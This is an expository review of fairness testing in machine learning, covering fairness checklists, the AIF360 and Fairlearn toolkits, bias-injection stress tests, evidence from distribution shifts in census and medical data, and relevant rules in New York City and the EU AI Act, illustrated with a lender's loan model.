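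Most fairness work at these companies depended on individuals who cared about it. They had little time for it, and some worried that raising problems would hurt their careers. One participant compared the role to being an "annoying squeaky wheel". Participants hoped a checklist would make fairness an official part of the process, so that pausing a project would no longer mark someone as a troublemaker. They had seen this happen with accessibility for disabled users. Teams that once shipped products with known accessibility problems now held those products back.

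The practitioners Madaio and colleagues consulted wanted a checklist that fitted their existing meetings, that each team could adapt, and that senior managers supported. They mainly feared that teams would treat it as a simple compliance exercise. One recalled software security checklists that had left people falsely confident. Another expected teams to game any item with a numerical target. Madaio and colleagues therefore left out fixed thresholds and wrote items to start discussions.

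Past experience with checklists was a further reason to involve the users. In the 1980s, misuse of checklists led to several airline crashes. Aircraft manufacturers had often written the lists, and airlines seldom adapted them. Pilots skipped or combined items that seemed to repeat other checks, and so missed critical steps. Surgeons at first refused to use checklists. Later research found that hospital staff used checklists more, and with better results, when they had helped design and introduce them.

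The comparison has limits because a pilot's checklist mostly covers known steps with right answers. Madaio and colleagues see a closer model in structural engineering, where a checklist confirms that the right people have met to discuss the risks. But they found little research on whether those checklists work.

The aviation warning also applies to technical tests. If AIF360 came with a fixed grid of 110 bias settings, a lender that found most of them implausible might skip the whole test. Letting users choose the range, as Sharma and colleagues suggest, would reduce that risk.

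### The checklist by stage

The finished *AI Fairness Checklist* by Madaio and colleagues has six stages: envision, define, prototype, build, launch and evolve. "Launch" covers deployment and "evolve" covers monitoring. The table lists some of its items, with examples of how a lender might apply them.

| Stage | Matters to consider | A lender's version |
|---|---|---|
| Envision | Whether the system should exist, and who gains or loses power | Decide whether the model may refuse people or only approve them |
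| Define | Data sources, fairness criteria and acceptable deviation from them | Question the definition of default and set a maximum gap |
| Prototype and build | Results on those criteria, tests with varied users, and differences between development and deployment | Run stress tests, then a trial with real applicants |
| Launch | Complaints, redress, and when to withdraw the system | Create an appeal route and name someone who can switch the model off |
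| Evolve | Unexpected groups of users, drift from the criteria, and changing social norms | Compare new applicants with those the team expected |

At most stages of the checklist, a team that finds a potential harm should revise the system. If the team cannot, it should document why and consider abandoning development or, after launch, shutting the system down. The checklist includes a warning that completing every item will not guarantee fairness.

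Bias injection would fit under "prototype" and "build", where teams consider how deployment might differ from development. Monitoring fairness after launch would be harder. Participants said their teams usually tracked speed, revenue and user numbers at that stage, but not fairness, even when they had tested for it before launch.

The 2020 study recorded what people thought would help but did not test whether the checklist reduced harm. A follow-up, *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (Madaio, Chen and colleagues, 2024), asked 13 practitioners from seven organisations to adapt the list to their own work. They found it hard to turn broad items into tasks. One liked the item about who gains or loses power but expected colleagues to ask what to do about it. It was also often unclear who should decide that an item was complete. Still, participants thought adapting the list together would teach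 teams about fairness and give them a shared vocabulary.

That benefit depends on people wanting to have the discussion. In *Towards a Non-Ideal Methodological Framework for Responsible ML* (2024), seven interviewees said that practitioners often have no incentive to have it. Conditions may have improved since 2020. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies and found that fairness testing had become more formal since 2023, although training and support remained uneven. Only two of the studies ran controlled experiments, so this literature mostly documents what practitioners report and provides little evidence of what works.

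### Toolkits and the "checkbox culture"

Like checklists, software can encourage people to tick boxes. For *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (2023), Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 30 machine-learning practitioners as they worked through a task. Eleven already knew Fairlearn, nine knew AIF360, and ten had no practical experience with algorithmic fairness.

All 30 participants considered how to build a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. The ten newcomers then had a tutorial on one of the toolkits and tackled a similar task, predicting who would make heavy use of medical services. This let Balayn and colleagues compare newcomers before and after the tutorial, and newcomers with experienced users.

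The toolkits helped newcomers think about fairness, which they did not naturally do before the tutorial. Afterwards they discussed unequal outcomes, compared metrics and considered remedies. But many participants took the toolkits at face value. They calculated every available metric without asking what it meant, or declared a model satisfactory once a metric reached a value they had often picked arbitrarily. Six of the ten newcomers did this, as did four of the nine people with more experience and two of the eleven most experienced.

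These figures support a modest version of the charge. Twelve of 30 people used the toolkits uncritically, but the study found no evidence that toolkits made people think less about wider questions of harm, such as whether the system should exist. The improvement among newcomers is hard to attribute to the toolkits, because nobody repeated the exercise without one. Some newcomers said the interviewer's questions taught them more than the toolkit did.

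Talking to others seems to have mattered for experienced users as well. Half of those who had learned the metrics mainly through code looked at every metric without considering what it meant. All ten participants who had worked more closely with researchers or with people from other disciplines chose metrics to suit the case. This is what supporters of discussion would expect, though people who seek out such contacts may already be more critical.

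Balayn and colleagues suggest adding warnings, attention checks and training to the toolkits. They concede that users do not always seem to heed the warnings already in Fairlearn. A stability score could easily become another number that users report without understanding.

### A checklist for deploying a fair algorithm

Sharma and colleagues did not write out the items on their practical checklist, so the version below is a reconstruction. The range of biases, the repeated runs and the untreated baseline come from their experiments, while the harms, thresholds and monitoring follow Madaio and colleagues. It includes results for each group because a smaller gap between groups can hide losses for everyone. The entries are for the lender in the earlier examples.

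| Item | The lender's entry | Software or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Harm and metric | Refusing people who would repay, measured by the true positive gap | Judgement |
| Known data biases | Up to half of group B's repayers may be missing, and up to 20% of the rest mislabelled | Judgement, informed by data checks |
| Range of tests | Every level of bias up to those limits, and a share of short credit histories from 40% to 70% | Judgement sets the range and software runs it |
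| Spread over repeated runs | Mean, standard deviation and worst result from at least five runs per setting | Software |
| Untreated baseline | The same results for an ordinary model, tuned as carefully | Software |
| Outcomes for each group | Approval rates, error rates and the number of creditworthy people refused | Software counts, and people judge the losses |
| Failure threshold | No deployment if the gap exceeds 0.25 anywhere in the range | Judgement sets it and software applies it |
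| Monitoring | Monthly approval rates, repayment records as they arrive, and a named person who can withdraw the model | Both |

Software can complete only the repeated runs and the baseline with little human help. Practitioners often get the choice of harm and metric wrong. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), 11 of 26 practitioners reported using ordinary performance metrics as a stand-in for fairness, and only three reported using explicit fairness metrics. Accuracy is a poor stand-in because it can rise while the approval gap widens, as happened for group B after the employer closed.

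The threshold needs the most care, because Sharma and colleagues set no pass mark for stability. As the previous section showed, the loan model breaks a limit of 0.25 if the range of short credit histories extends to 70%, but passes if the range stops at 50%. A team under pressure to launch could game the checklist by narrowing the range, without changing the threshold.

Sampling error creates another loophole. In the original audit, the model passes if the limit applies to the estimated gap and fails if it applies to the upper end of the 95% interval. The lender should settle both the range and the rule before it sees any results, and someone outside the development team should approve later changes. This would not prevent all gaming, but it would leave a record of who relaxed the test.

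### CheckList and tests of a finished model

Sharma and colleagues present their tests as an addition to existing suites such as CheckList. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, designed CheckList for models that process language. Despite its name, it is neither a list of discussion topics nor a set of pass marks. It is a grid that helps users to invent tests, with software to generate examples. The rows are capabilities, such as understanding negation or treating groups fairly, and the columns are three types of test:

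- **Minimum functionality:** simple cases with known answers. A model that judges whether a text is positive or negative should not call "The food is not poor" negative.
- **Invariance:** changes that should make no difference, such as replacing one city's name with another.
- **Directional expectation:** changes with a predictable effect. Adding an insult to a customer's message should not make the model rate it as more positive.

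One of these tests exposed a gender bias. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a question-answering model short texts stating that a man was not a doctor and a woman was, then asked who the doctor was. The model wrongly chose the man 89% of the time. When they swapped the roles, it made the opposite mistake only 3% of the time.

A lender could use the same method to check that raising an applicant's income, with everything else unchanged, never turns an approval into a refusal. It could also check that changing only the applicant's group does not affect the decision, but this invariance test would miss a great deal. The earlier model that used only income would always pass it and still have a gap of 0.20 between groups' true positive rates. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly warn that a model that passes their own fairness tests may still be unfair, though not enough to fail them.

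CheckList examines a finished model from the outside, so it works even when a vendor will not reveal its training method. Bias injection examines a training method instead. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that users cannot apply CheckList directly to labelling errors or to biases among the people who label data, so the two methods complement each other.

CheckList also offers some evidence that prompts help more than software. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Those without guidance found an average of 2.2 bugs they considered worth fixing. Those with a short description of the capabilities found 5.5, and those who also had software for generating examples found 6.2. Most of the improvement came from the description, though each group had only six people. In Balayn and colleagues' study, only 20% of participants mentioned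 distribution shift as a limitation of fairness methods. Even a page in each toolkit's documentation listing the biases and shifts to consider might therefore lead users to run tests they would not otherwise have thought of.

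## Do tests with injected bias predict failures under real shifts?

Bias injection helps a lender choose an algorithm only if the algorithms that do badly on deliberately damaged data also do badly when data changes in real use. Nobody appears to have checked this directly. There is good evidence that a model that is fair in one population can be unfair in another, but the shifts behind those failures look quite different from the biases that Sharma and colleagues inject.

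### Models moved between states and years

Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, built five prediction tasks from an annual US census survey, such as predicting who earns more than $50,000 or who has public health insurance. Each task covers all 50 states and Puerto Rico in every year from 2014 to 2018, giving 255 datasets with the same features and labels. Researchers can therefore train a model on one real population and test it on another.

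Ding and colleagues trained an income model on data from a single state and tested it on the other 49. Accuracy and the demographic parity gap between racial groups could each rise or fall. Even after they set separate thresholds by race so that the model met demographic parity in its training state, it could still miss parity elsewhere. Even when they trained and tested within the same state, the loss of accuracy from the thresholds varied from less than 1% in some states to nearly 5% in others.

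Time made much less difference. When Ding and colleagues trained on national data from 2014 and tested on each year up to 2018, accuracy fell slightly but the parity gap stayed almost constant. This was true of the plain model and of models adjusted with exponentiated gradient, group thresholds or a pre-processing method that re-encodes the data. They do not settle why. The result is mildly reassuring for a lender that stays in one market, but national data average out local changes such as the closure of a large employer, and the United States had no recession in those years.

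### Models moved between clinics and hospitals

Some failures in medical settings were larger. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022), Schrouff, Harris and colleagues trained a model to identify skin conditions from photographs and patient details, using 12,024 cases from an online dermatology service in two US states. On 1,924 other cases from the same service, the model's accuracy differed by only 1.05 percentage points between age groups. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, it differed by 12.86 points.

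Their second model predicted which intensive care patients would stay more than three days. They trained it on patients in a hospital's general units and tested it on patients in the same hospital's cardiac units. In the general units, the model was less accurate for patients aged 45 to 64 than for other patients, but in the cardiac units it was more accurate for them. Comparing only the size of the accuracy gap between age groups would have missed this reversal, because the gap was about 7 points in both.

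Schrouff and colleagues then adjusted the intensive care model's outputs to meet equalized odds across age groups in the general units. The accuracy gap there fell from 7 points to 0.8. In the cardiac units, the accuracy gap rose to 11.4 points and the equalized odds gap grew from 0.05 to 0.16, so the adjustment made the model less fair for the new patients than leaving it alone would have. This is only one method on one task, but it clearly shows that a correction can pass a fairness audit in the original setting and still fail in a new one.

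A model's average performance can also hide much of its deterioration in particular subgroups. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called SHIFT, which looks for subgroups in which performance has fallen by more than a chosen amount. It uses one part of the data to find a candidate subgroup and the rest to check that the drop is not due to chance. It also separates losses caused by a change in the mix of people from losses caused by a change in how features relate to outcomes.

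| Model | Moved from | Moved to | Average loss of accuracy | Loss in the subgroup | Subgroup's share of new population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public health insurance | Nebraska | Louisiana | 13.7% | 19.4% | 50.6% |
| Unplanned return to hospital | Academic hospital | Safety-net hospital | 6.1% | 15.4% | 41.8% |

Users of SHIFT do not choose the subgroups by race or sex, and the test measures accuracy, so the uneven drops in these figures do not necessarily mean unfairness between sensitive groups. They do show how much an average can understate the loss for many of the people affected. In the insurance example, Singh and colleagues also found that retraining the model for everyone made it worse for some people, while an update aimed at the affected subgroup avoided much of this harm.

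The most recent evidence concerns methods that give a small group more influence in training, either by weighting its records more heavily or by adding copied or synthetic ones. *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* (Kumar and Rose, 2026) tested several of these methods in simulations and on hospital data. In the simulations, most of them helped the model rank the smaller group's cases by risk, but only when the features predicted the outcome differently in the two groups. When the features predicted the outcome the same way in both, the methods just added noise.

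For the hospital data, Kumar and Rose predicted deaths among heart failure patients. They trained models on records from a Boston hospital, or from Stanford in 2016–2019, and tested them on Stanford patients from 2021–2024. They conclude that the effect on fairness depends on the type of model and on how closely the new patients resemble the training data. A hospital that tried a method on one type of model, or on its own past patients, could not safely assume the same result with other models or patients.

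Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Face4FairShifts*, built a comparable test for images, with 100,000 faces in four styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. They tested six methods, most of them designed to stay fair under shift, each on a style left out of its training data. When the task was to recognise elderly people, the average demographic parity gap between men and women was 0.12 to 0.16.

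The methods' ranking also changed between benchmarks. One method, EIIL, had the smallest parity gap between Black people and others on an older pair of datasets but only the fourth smallest on the new one. Few deployed systems must move from photographs to sketches, so the size of these gaps is a poor guide to what a lender or hospital should expect. The change in ranking is more relevant, because injecting bias helps in choosing an algorithm only if a ranking under one kind of shift holds under others.

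### How injected biases differ from real shifts

To find out why fairness had failed to carry over, Schrouff and colleagues tested which parts of the data had changed. They started with a diagram of causes, which in the skin example shows age and sex affecting which conditions people have, and all three affecting the photographs. For each item in the diagram, they weighted the two datasets so that its causes were distributed the same way in both, then checked whether the item itself still differed.

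In the skin data, the Colombian patients were older, and three conditions were more or less common than the patients' age and sex would explain. The photographs also differed between the two datasets for patients of the same age and sex with the same condition, perhaps partly because some cases in Colombia came with more images. In the intensive care data, the two sets of patients differed in age, sex, other illnesses and treatments. Schrouff and colleagues call such shifts compound. They warn that their tests can miss changes when data are scarce, so the true shifts may have been more complicated.

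Sharma and colleagues change much less. Their β and ν settings remove or relabel some of group B's records at random, without changing what repayers and defaulters look like. Asiaee and Aryan proved that equalized odds carries over exactly between two populations that differ only in this way, at least when the labels used for scoring are correct. But after its adjustment, the intensive care model had an equalized odds gap of almost zero in the general units and 0.16 in the cardiac units, so the two kinds of unit must have differed in some other way.

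This comparison is slightly unfair to bias injection, because Sharma and colleagues designed it to imitate damaged training data, not a move to another hospital. A lender that trains on a distorted file and then serves the real population also faces a shift, and β and ν describe one version of it. But real damage can take other forms. When Singh and colleagues investigated the model that predicted returns to hospital, SHIFT flagged the number of emergency visits, which the two hospitals had extracted from their records in different ways. After the researchers corrected this number, the change in patients' features no longer caused a significant loss in any subgroup.

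No value of β or ν would reproduce that error. The sandbox tool could, because it can corrupt features and combine several biases, but its user would have to think of the problem first.

The size of an injected shift matters as well as its kind. *Chasing Fairness Under Distribution Shift* (2023) tested a training method on artificially shifted versions of standard datasets. Under one fairly mild shift of the Adult dataset, the method's equalized odds gap was 85% smaller than that of the next best method. Its lead shrank as the shifts grew, because it relies on an approximation that is accurate only for small changes. A lender that tested only mild shifts would not see this decline.

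### Tests that start from disputed data

Bias injection also depends on the original data being correct, because the test uses them as the unbiased baseline and takes its scoring labels from them. If the data are already biased, the test measures only the effect of the added bias.

In the earlier case, 50 mislabelled repayers in group B hid a true positive gap of 0.20. Suppose that all 50 have low incomes and that the model approves people with high incomes. The lender injects under-representation bias by removing more and more of group B's recorded repayers from the training data. The model's rule does not change until fewer than a sixth of them remain.

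| Share of group B's recorded repayers kept in training | Gap in true positive rates, by the lender's labels | Real gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The lender would conclude that its model was fair and very stable, and it would be right only about the stability.

Researchers run these tests on public datasets such as Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes all three as de facto benchmarks in the field and acknowledges that they have problems. COMPAS, for example, records whether the police arrested someone again, not whether that person committed another crime. If the police watch one group more closely, its members will have more recorded offences for the same behaviour. A test that starts from these labels counts the extra offences as a real difference in behaviour.

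Adult has a different fault, the income threshold in its label, which records whether a person earned more than $50,000 in the early 1990s. Ding and colleagues traced the data to a 1994 census survey and found that this threshold was at the 76th percentile of income overall, but at the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. Because few people in those groups have the favourable label, a simple model can be right about 93% of women and 91% of Black people, compared with 85% of everyone, mostly by predicting low incomes. Models usually make more mistakes about disadvantaged groups, so Adult reverses the usual pattern.

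Because the original survey recorded exact incomes, Ding and colleagues could move the threshold and repeat the analysis. With a threshold near $25,000, close to the median income, achieving demographic parity or equal opportunity reduced accuracy much more than it did near $50,000. When they used exponentiated gradient to enforce demographic parity, the equal opportunity gap grew steadily as the threshold rose. Even if Adult's labels are accurate, the results depend on an arbitrary threshold chosen decades ago. More than 300 fairness papers had used Adult by 2021, and Sharma and colleagues used it too.

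Because of this problem, Akpinar and colleagues recommend synthetic data for most users of their sandbox. They see a possible exception when a user knows that a group is under-represented, because adding more of the same bias might then show how the existing bias affects the model. This works only if the relation between bias and unfairness is the same below and above the existing level of bias, an assumption they leave for others to test. That assumption would often fail in the loan example, because the model's gap stays flat over a long range and then jumps.

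Synthetic data avoid disputes over labels because the true labels are known. But they are less realistic in their detail than real data, which makes it harder to know whether the results apply to a real population.

### How the choice of test data changes the result

The test data can distort a fairness measurement even when the model stays the same. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Whence Is A Model Fair?*, argue that a random test set inherits the biases of the training data, some of which may come from past practices that will not continue. They scored a model on several subsets of its test data. One had equal numbers of men and women with each label. Another came from propensity score matching, which here means pairing men and women with similar scores from a predictive model. These are some of their results on Adult:

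| Test data | Share of the full test set | Accuracy | Gap in true positive rates | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 83% | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Balanced by sex and label | 15% | 69% | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Matched pairs | 19% | 91% | 0.03 | 0.00 |

As the algebra predicts, changing the numbers of men and women with each label in the balanced subset affects accuracy and approval rates but barely changes the gap in true positive rates. The matched subset, which Peng and colleagues treat as the people whom the model does not discriminate against, is harder to interpret because the matching selects men and women with similar predicted outcomes. A parity gap near zero is therefore largely built into the method.

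Their broader and more useful recommendation is to replace a single fairness score with a curve that shows how the score changes with the make-up of the test data. A lender could draw such a curve for the mixes of applicants it expects, without relying on matching.

Errors in the test labels are more serious, because they can reverse a trend. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) studied models that mark which pixels belong to an object. They kept the original outlines in pictures of men and shrank the outlines in a growing share of the pictures of women. They then compared the model's accuracy for men and women, once against the shrunken outlines and once against the originals.

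| Women's pictures with damaged outlines | Gap measured with damaged labels | Gap measured with original labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.4 points | 5.5 points |
| 75% | 10.0 points | 17.0 points |

An auditor with only the damaged labels would have thought the model had become slightly fairer, when the real gap had tripled. Damaged labels can also exaggerate the gap. When half of the women's outlines were too large instead of too small, the measured gap was 8.3 points and the real one was 1.7. Parikh and colleagues call this the "biased ruler effect" and warn that closing the measured gap could widen the real one.

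Parikh and colleagues also propose a way to look for biased labels before relying on them. They train models on part of the data and flag places in the rest where a confident prediction disagrees with the label. With no injected bias, the flagged error rate was about 3% for both men and women. When half of the women's outlines were made too small, it rose to 15% for women and stayed about the same for men. The signal weakened when all the women's outlines were wrong, because the models had learned to reproduce the error.

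A lender could run a similar check on its loan file before injecting any bias. A high rate of disagreement might mean that the labels were wrong, or that one group's cases were harder to predict. Checking a small sample of records by hand would be slower but more reliable.

### Fragility without realism

Supporters of bias injection can reply that a test can expose a weakness without imitating reality. If an algorithm's fairness gap jumps when a few of group B's records go missing, the lender has reason to be cautious whatever shift comes later. This is plausible for some weaknesses. For example, grid search can select a very different model after a small change in the data, which would be a problem under almost any shift.

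The reply is less convincing for algorithms that pass. Group thresholds kept the average gap in true positive rates below 0.08 on all five of Sharma and colleagues' datasets. This test favored them because removing repayers at random does not change the share of the remaining repayers who score above a threshold. A shift in the features can change the scores. The intensive care model failed after an adjustment from the same family of methods, even though the adjustment had worked almost perfectly on the original patients.

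A failure in an injection test is therefore more informative than a pass, as long as the amount of injected bias is plausible. If an algorithm fails only when 90% of a group's favourable cases are missing, a lender with fairly complete records could reasonably ignore the failure.

Injecting bias is better justified when the aim is to check a measuring tool. Schrouff and colleagues did this themselves when they removed some younger patients with one skin condition from a dataset and confirmed that their tests correctly located the change. Realism mattered less because they only needed to know whether the tests could find a change they had made.

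A lender entering a known market can also measure the gap directly by collecting some data there early, as Schrouff and colleagues recommend. With 100 creditworthy applicants from each group, a measured gap of 0.20 would have a 95% interval of about 0.08 to 0.32. That estimate is imprecise, but unlike a test with injected bias, it comes from the lender's actual applicants. However, the lender has to wait to see who repays, while injection can give an answer the same day and can also cover places where the lender has no data.

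### A study that would settle the question

Researchers could test the value of bias injection with data that already exist. Ding and colleagues' census tasks would be a good start, because they cover many real populations and, unlike a lender's file, record the outcome for everyone. The study might work like this:

1. Train each fairness algorithm on one state with many levels of injected bias, and rank the algorithms by how little their error rates and fairness gaps change.
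2. Train the same algorithms on that state's original data, test them in every other state and in later years, and rank them by how much their results deteriorate.
3. Compare the two rankings, then repeat the process with each state as the starting point.
4. Check whether the injection ranking predicts the real losses better than an ordinary audit in the home state does.

The last step is essential because an injection test that predicted failures no better than a standard audit would not be worth the extra computing time.

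A common measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of algorithms and d is the difference between an algorithm's two ranks. It is 1 when the rankings are identical, and it averages 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose the injection test ranks five algorithms 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the real losses rank them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Then Σd² is 4 and ρ is 0.8. That looks like strong agreement, but unrelated rankings of five algorithms would agree at least this well about 7% of the time. The study would need more algorithms and many starting states. With nine algorithms and 50 states, Sharma and colleagues' full procedure would take 247,500 training runs, which is feasible for simple models on tables of data.

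Nobody appears to have published a study that tests this directly, although existing results allow a partial comparison. When Taturyan and colleagues moved models from California to other states, post-processing left a smaller demographic parity gap than exponentiated gradient did. In Sharma and colleagues' injection tests, exponentiated gradient usually had a smaller gap than group thresholds, a post-processing method. The order is reversed, but the two experiments used different fairness metrics and this is only one pair of methods, so the reversal is a reason to run the full study but does not show that the injection ranking is wrong.

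*FairSelect* covers more methods and comes closest to a direct comparison. On synthetic data with deliberately added biases, the fairness techniques generally reduced the gaps they targeted. When the researchers applied them to stroke prediction for real patients with atrial fibrillation, some combinations improved both fairness and predictions, while others did nothing or made matters worse. Success on the synthetic data therefore did not reliably predict success on the real patients. However, each synthetic dataset had a bias that suited a particular technique, which partly explains the good results there. The real test also changed both the task and the population, so the difference in results may not be due to the population shift alone.

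A census study could not reproduce a problem like the differently extracted emergency visits, because the survey asks the same questions in every state. For that, researchers would need records from several hospitals or lenders, with outcomes and sensitive attributes for each. Few medical studies report even tests at new sites or fairness audits. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of AI for fetal ultrasound. Only 27 had tested a model at a centre that did not supply training data, and 11 had audited fairness. None had tested a mitigation method on new patients in a study planned in advance.

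## Would practitioners use the new routines, and who would maintain them?

However well a stress test predicts real failures, it is useful only if people run it. Current use of AIF360 and Fairlearn gives a rough idea of whether practitioners would, and the record of similar projects suggests how long the code might last.

### What developers use the toolkits for

Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, searched GitHub for projects that use any of 13 Python fairness libraries. Of 1,885 candidates, only 204 called the libraries' functions. About 71% of those were for learning or exploration, such as tutorials and toy services. The other 60 addressed real problems, most often monitoring models or approving credit.

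The 71% is probably too high, because Das and colleagues excluded real-world projects with a single contributor but kept tutorials by single authors. They also could not see the private code of banks and hospitals. A single project can also have many users. The sample includes KServe, which runs models in production, and PyCaret, which automates much of model building. If PyCaret adopted a stress test, it could reach people who have never read Fairlearn's documentation.

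In 83% of the real-world projects, developers looked for bias with basic counts and rates, such as false positives. Only 17% directly used a ready-made group metric, and none used metrics for subgroups or individuals. Most developers may still have compared groups, since anyone can calculate a false positive rate for each one. But they had little use for most of the 71 metrics in AIF360.

In these projects, 45% of the mitigation methods were in-processing, 38% were pre-processing and 17% were post-processing. Post-processing was used least even though it did best in Cruz and Hardt's experiments. Some of the projects predate that result, and some developers can't legally set thresholds by group, but how often a method is used is still a poor guide to how well it works.

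Das and colleagues also analysed 4,212 issue reports and comments from the libraries' GitHub pages, using software that groups texts by the words they share. A third of the discussion was about datasets, and a fifth was requests for opinions. They conclude that users often don't know what fairness means in their own case, how to use the libraries effectively, or how to check the results after applying a mitigation algorithm.

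The counts support that last point only loosely, because validation made up less than a tenth of the discussion and the comments mix users' questions with maintainers' debates about the code. But a user who doesn't realise a result needs checking won't post a question about it.

### What first-time users did

An earlier study, *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022), recruited 11 practitioners who had met fairness problems in their jobs but had never used a toolkit. Each first used data on about 650 Portuguese pupils to build a model predicting which pupils needed tutoring. In an hour-long interview, they then explored AIF360 and Fairlearn, chose one and tried it on their model while thinking aloud. The study also surveyed other practitioners online, and each question received between 21 and 56 answers.

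Most of the 11 copied code from the tutorials. Only one tried to work out what the choice of metric or sensitive attribute would imply. Seven planned to make the model fair by removing or ignoring attributes such as sex, and none of them considered that other features might carry the same information. Seven people had set out to predict a number, such as a grade, but five of them switched to sorting pupils into categories because the toolkits supported that better.

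People tend to copy when they have only an hour with unfamiliar software, but the survey suggests that they work in much the same way in their ordinary jobs. Fourteen of 24 respondents said they would look for the fastest solution to a fairness problem. Only five of 31 said their organisation had a defined process for such problems.

These habits are a good argument for including a stress test in the toolkit's example, because people who copy the example will run the test. The switch from predicting grades to sorting pupils shows how much a toolkit's contents can shape what its users do. But people would also copy the example's settings. A lender that pasted in an example about missing records might never test for mislabelled repayers, even though mislabelling did far more damage in the earlier loan example.

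### Whether a loop is enough

A sceptic can reply that Fairlearn already has all the necessary parts. Suppose the lender has its loans in two tables, `train` and `test`, and wants to see what happens as group B's repayers go missing:

```python
results = []
for beta in [1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5]:
    for seed in range(5):
        rng = np.random.default_rng(seed)
        drop = ((train.group == "B") & (train.repaid == 1)
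                & (rng.random(len(train)) > beta))
        biased = train[~drop]
        model = clone(base_model).fit(biased[features], biased.repaid)
        audit = MetricFrame(metrics=true_positive_rate,
                            y_true=test.repaid,
                            y_pred=model.predict(test[features]),
                            sensitive_features=test.group)
        results.append((beta, seed, audit.difference()))
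```

A competent programmer could write this in a few minutes. One project in Das and colleagues' sample has a similar loop that runs several algorithms on the Adult dataset at 21 settings of a "mixing factor" and records accuracy and fairness each time. But the project belongs to a research group, and Das and colleagues did not count how many other projects tested their models on altered data.

The loop works for an ordinary model but not for most of the algorithms a lender would want to compare. Many of them also need each person's group as an input, and many of AIF360's expect the data in the toolkit's own format. A lender comparing five methods might therefore have to write several versions of the loop, whereas a shared routine would have to handle these differences only once.

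A home-made loop can also go wrong without warning. If the lender damages the data before splitting it, the test set will have the same errors as the training set. If an algorithm crashes at one setting and the loop continues, the loop may score the previous algorithm's predictions under the crashed algorithm's name. Even the code above has a weakness, because `difference()` ignores the direction of the gap.

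The code reuses the same five random seeds at every level of bias, so each record missing at 0.8 is also missing at 0.6. This makes the levels easier to compare, for the same reason that shared splits help when comparing algorithms. Few people writing a quick loop would think to reuse the seeds, but a library routine could have this built in.

A lender with one model and one suspected bias can therefore manage with a loop. The proposed routine would be much more useful for comparing algorithms, which is also where Sharma and colleagues found the largest differences.

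### Too many results to report

More output could further confuse people who already struggle with the basic metrics. AIF360's introduction, which the software directory Ecosyste.ms reproduces, says it "may be confusing" to work out which metrics and algorithms suit a given case. Testing nine algorithms under Sharma and colleagues' 110 bias settings would produce 3,960 averages, with an error rate and three fairness gaps for each combination.

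Someone has to summarize these figures, and a team that wants to launch its model can choose the summary that makes the model look best. In the earlier loan example, the plain model refused everyone in group B at four of the 100 under-representation settings, but the average size of its true positive gap over all 100 was about 0.22, within a limit of 0.25. A report with only the average would be accurate but would hide those four settings.

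A team could also cheat by repeating a noisy test on different splits of the data and reporting the best result. Suppose the true gap is 0.20, the limit is 0.15, and the lender uses a test set as large as the one in the first audit. The model would pass by luck about 12% of the time. With ten independent test sets, the chance of at least one pass would be about 70%. Different splits of a single file overlap, so the real chance would be lower.

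The risk that teams will report only favorable results is a good reason to design the routine carefully but a weak reason to leave it out. A team that writes its own test loop can be just as selective, and has no standard report to depart from. By default, the routine could show the worst result next to the average, list any runs that failed, and save every run with its settings and seed. A dishonest team could delete the saved file, but an auditor who knew that the software produced one could ask to see it, and could choose some of the settings.

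A short default report would also help honest users. The lender might only need to report that its gap stays below 0.25 until more than 80% of group B's repayers are missing, with the full results available to anyone who wants them.

### What the law requires

In Deng and colleagues' survey, 22 of 24 respondents said stakeholder demand was important in deciding whether to test for fairness. A legal duty ought to create such demand, but the two best-known rules create only weak demand for tests under shift.

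New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that play a substantial part in hiring or promotion. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest one. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group scoring above the median instead of the selection rate.

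The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require a test under shift. If the loan model were a hiring tool, the audit would report a ratio of 0.70. After the change in group B's base rate, the ratio would fall to 0.45, but the employer might not find out until the next yearly audit. MetricFrame can already calculate all these figures, so the law creates demand for the toolkits' existing functions but not for the routines Sharma and colleagues want to add.

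The European Union's AI Act comes closer. It treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Article 10, on data governance, requires the provider of such a system to examine its training, validation and test data for biases likely to lead to discrimination, and to take suitable steps against them. It also directly addresses one cause of distribution shift by requiring the data to reflect the place and setting in which people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires.

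Article 15, on accuracy and robustness, requires a high-risk system to perform consistently throughout its life and to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. A lender could offer stress test results as evidence that its model meets this standard. But neither article mentions bias injection or lists shifts to test, so the lender could also rely on other evidence. Article 9 may help more against selective reporting, because it requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds they defined in advance.

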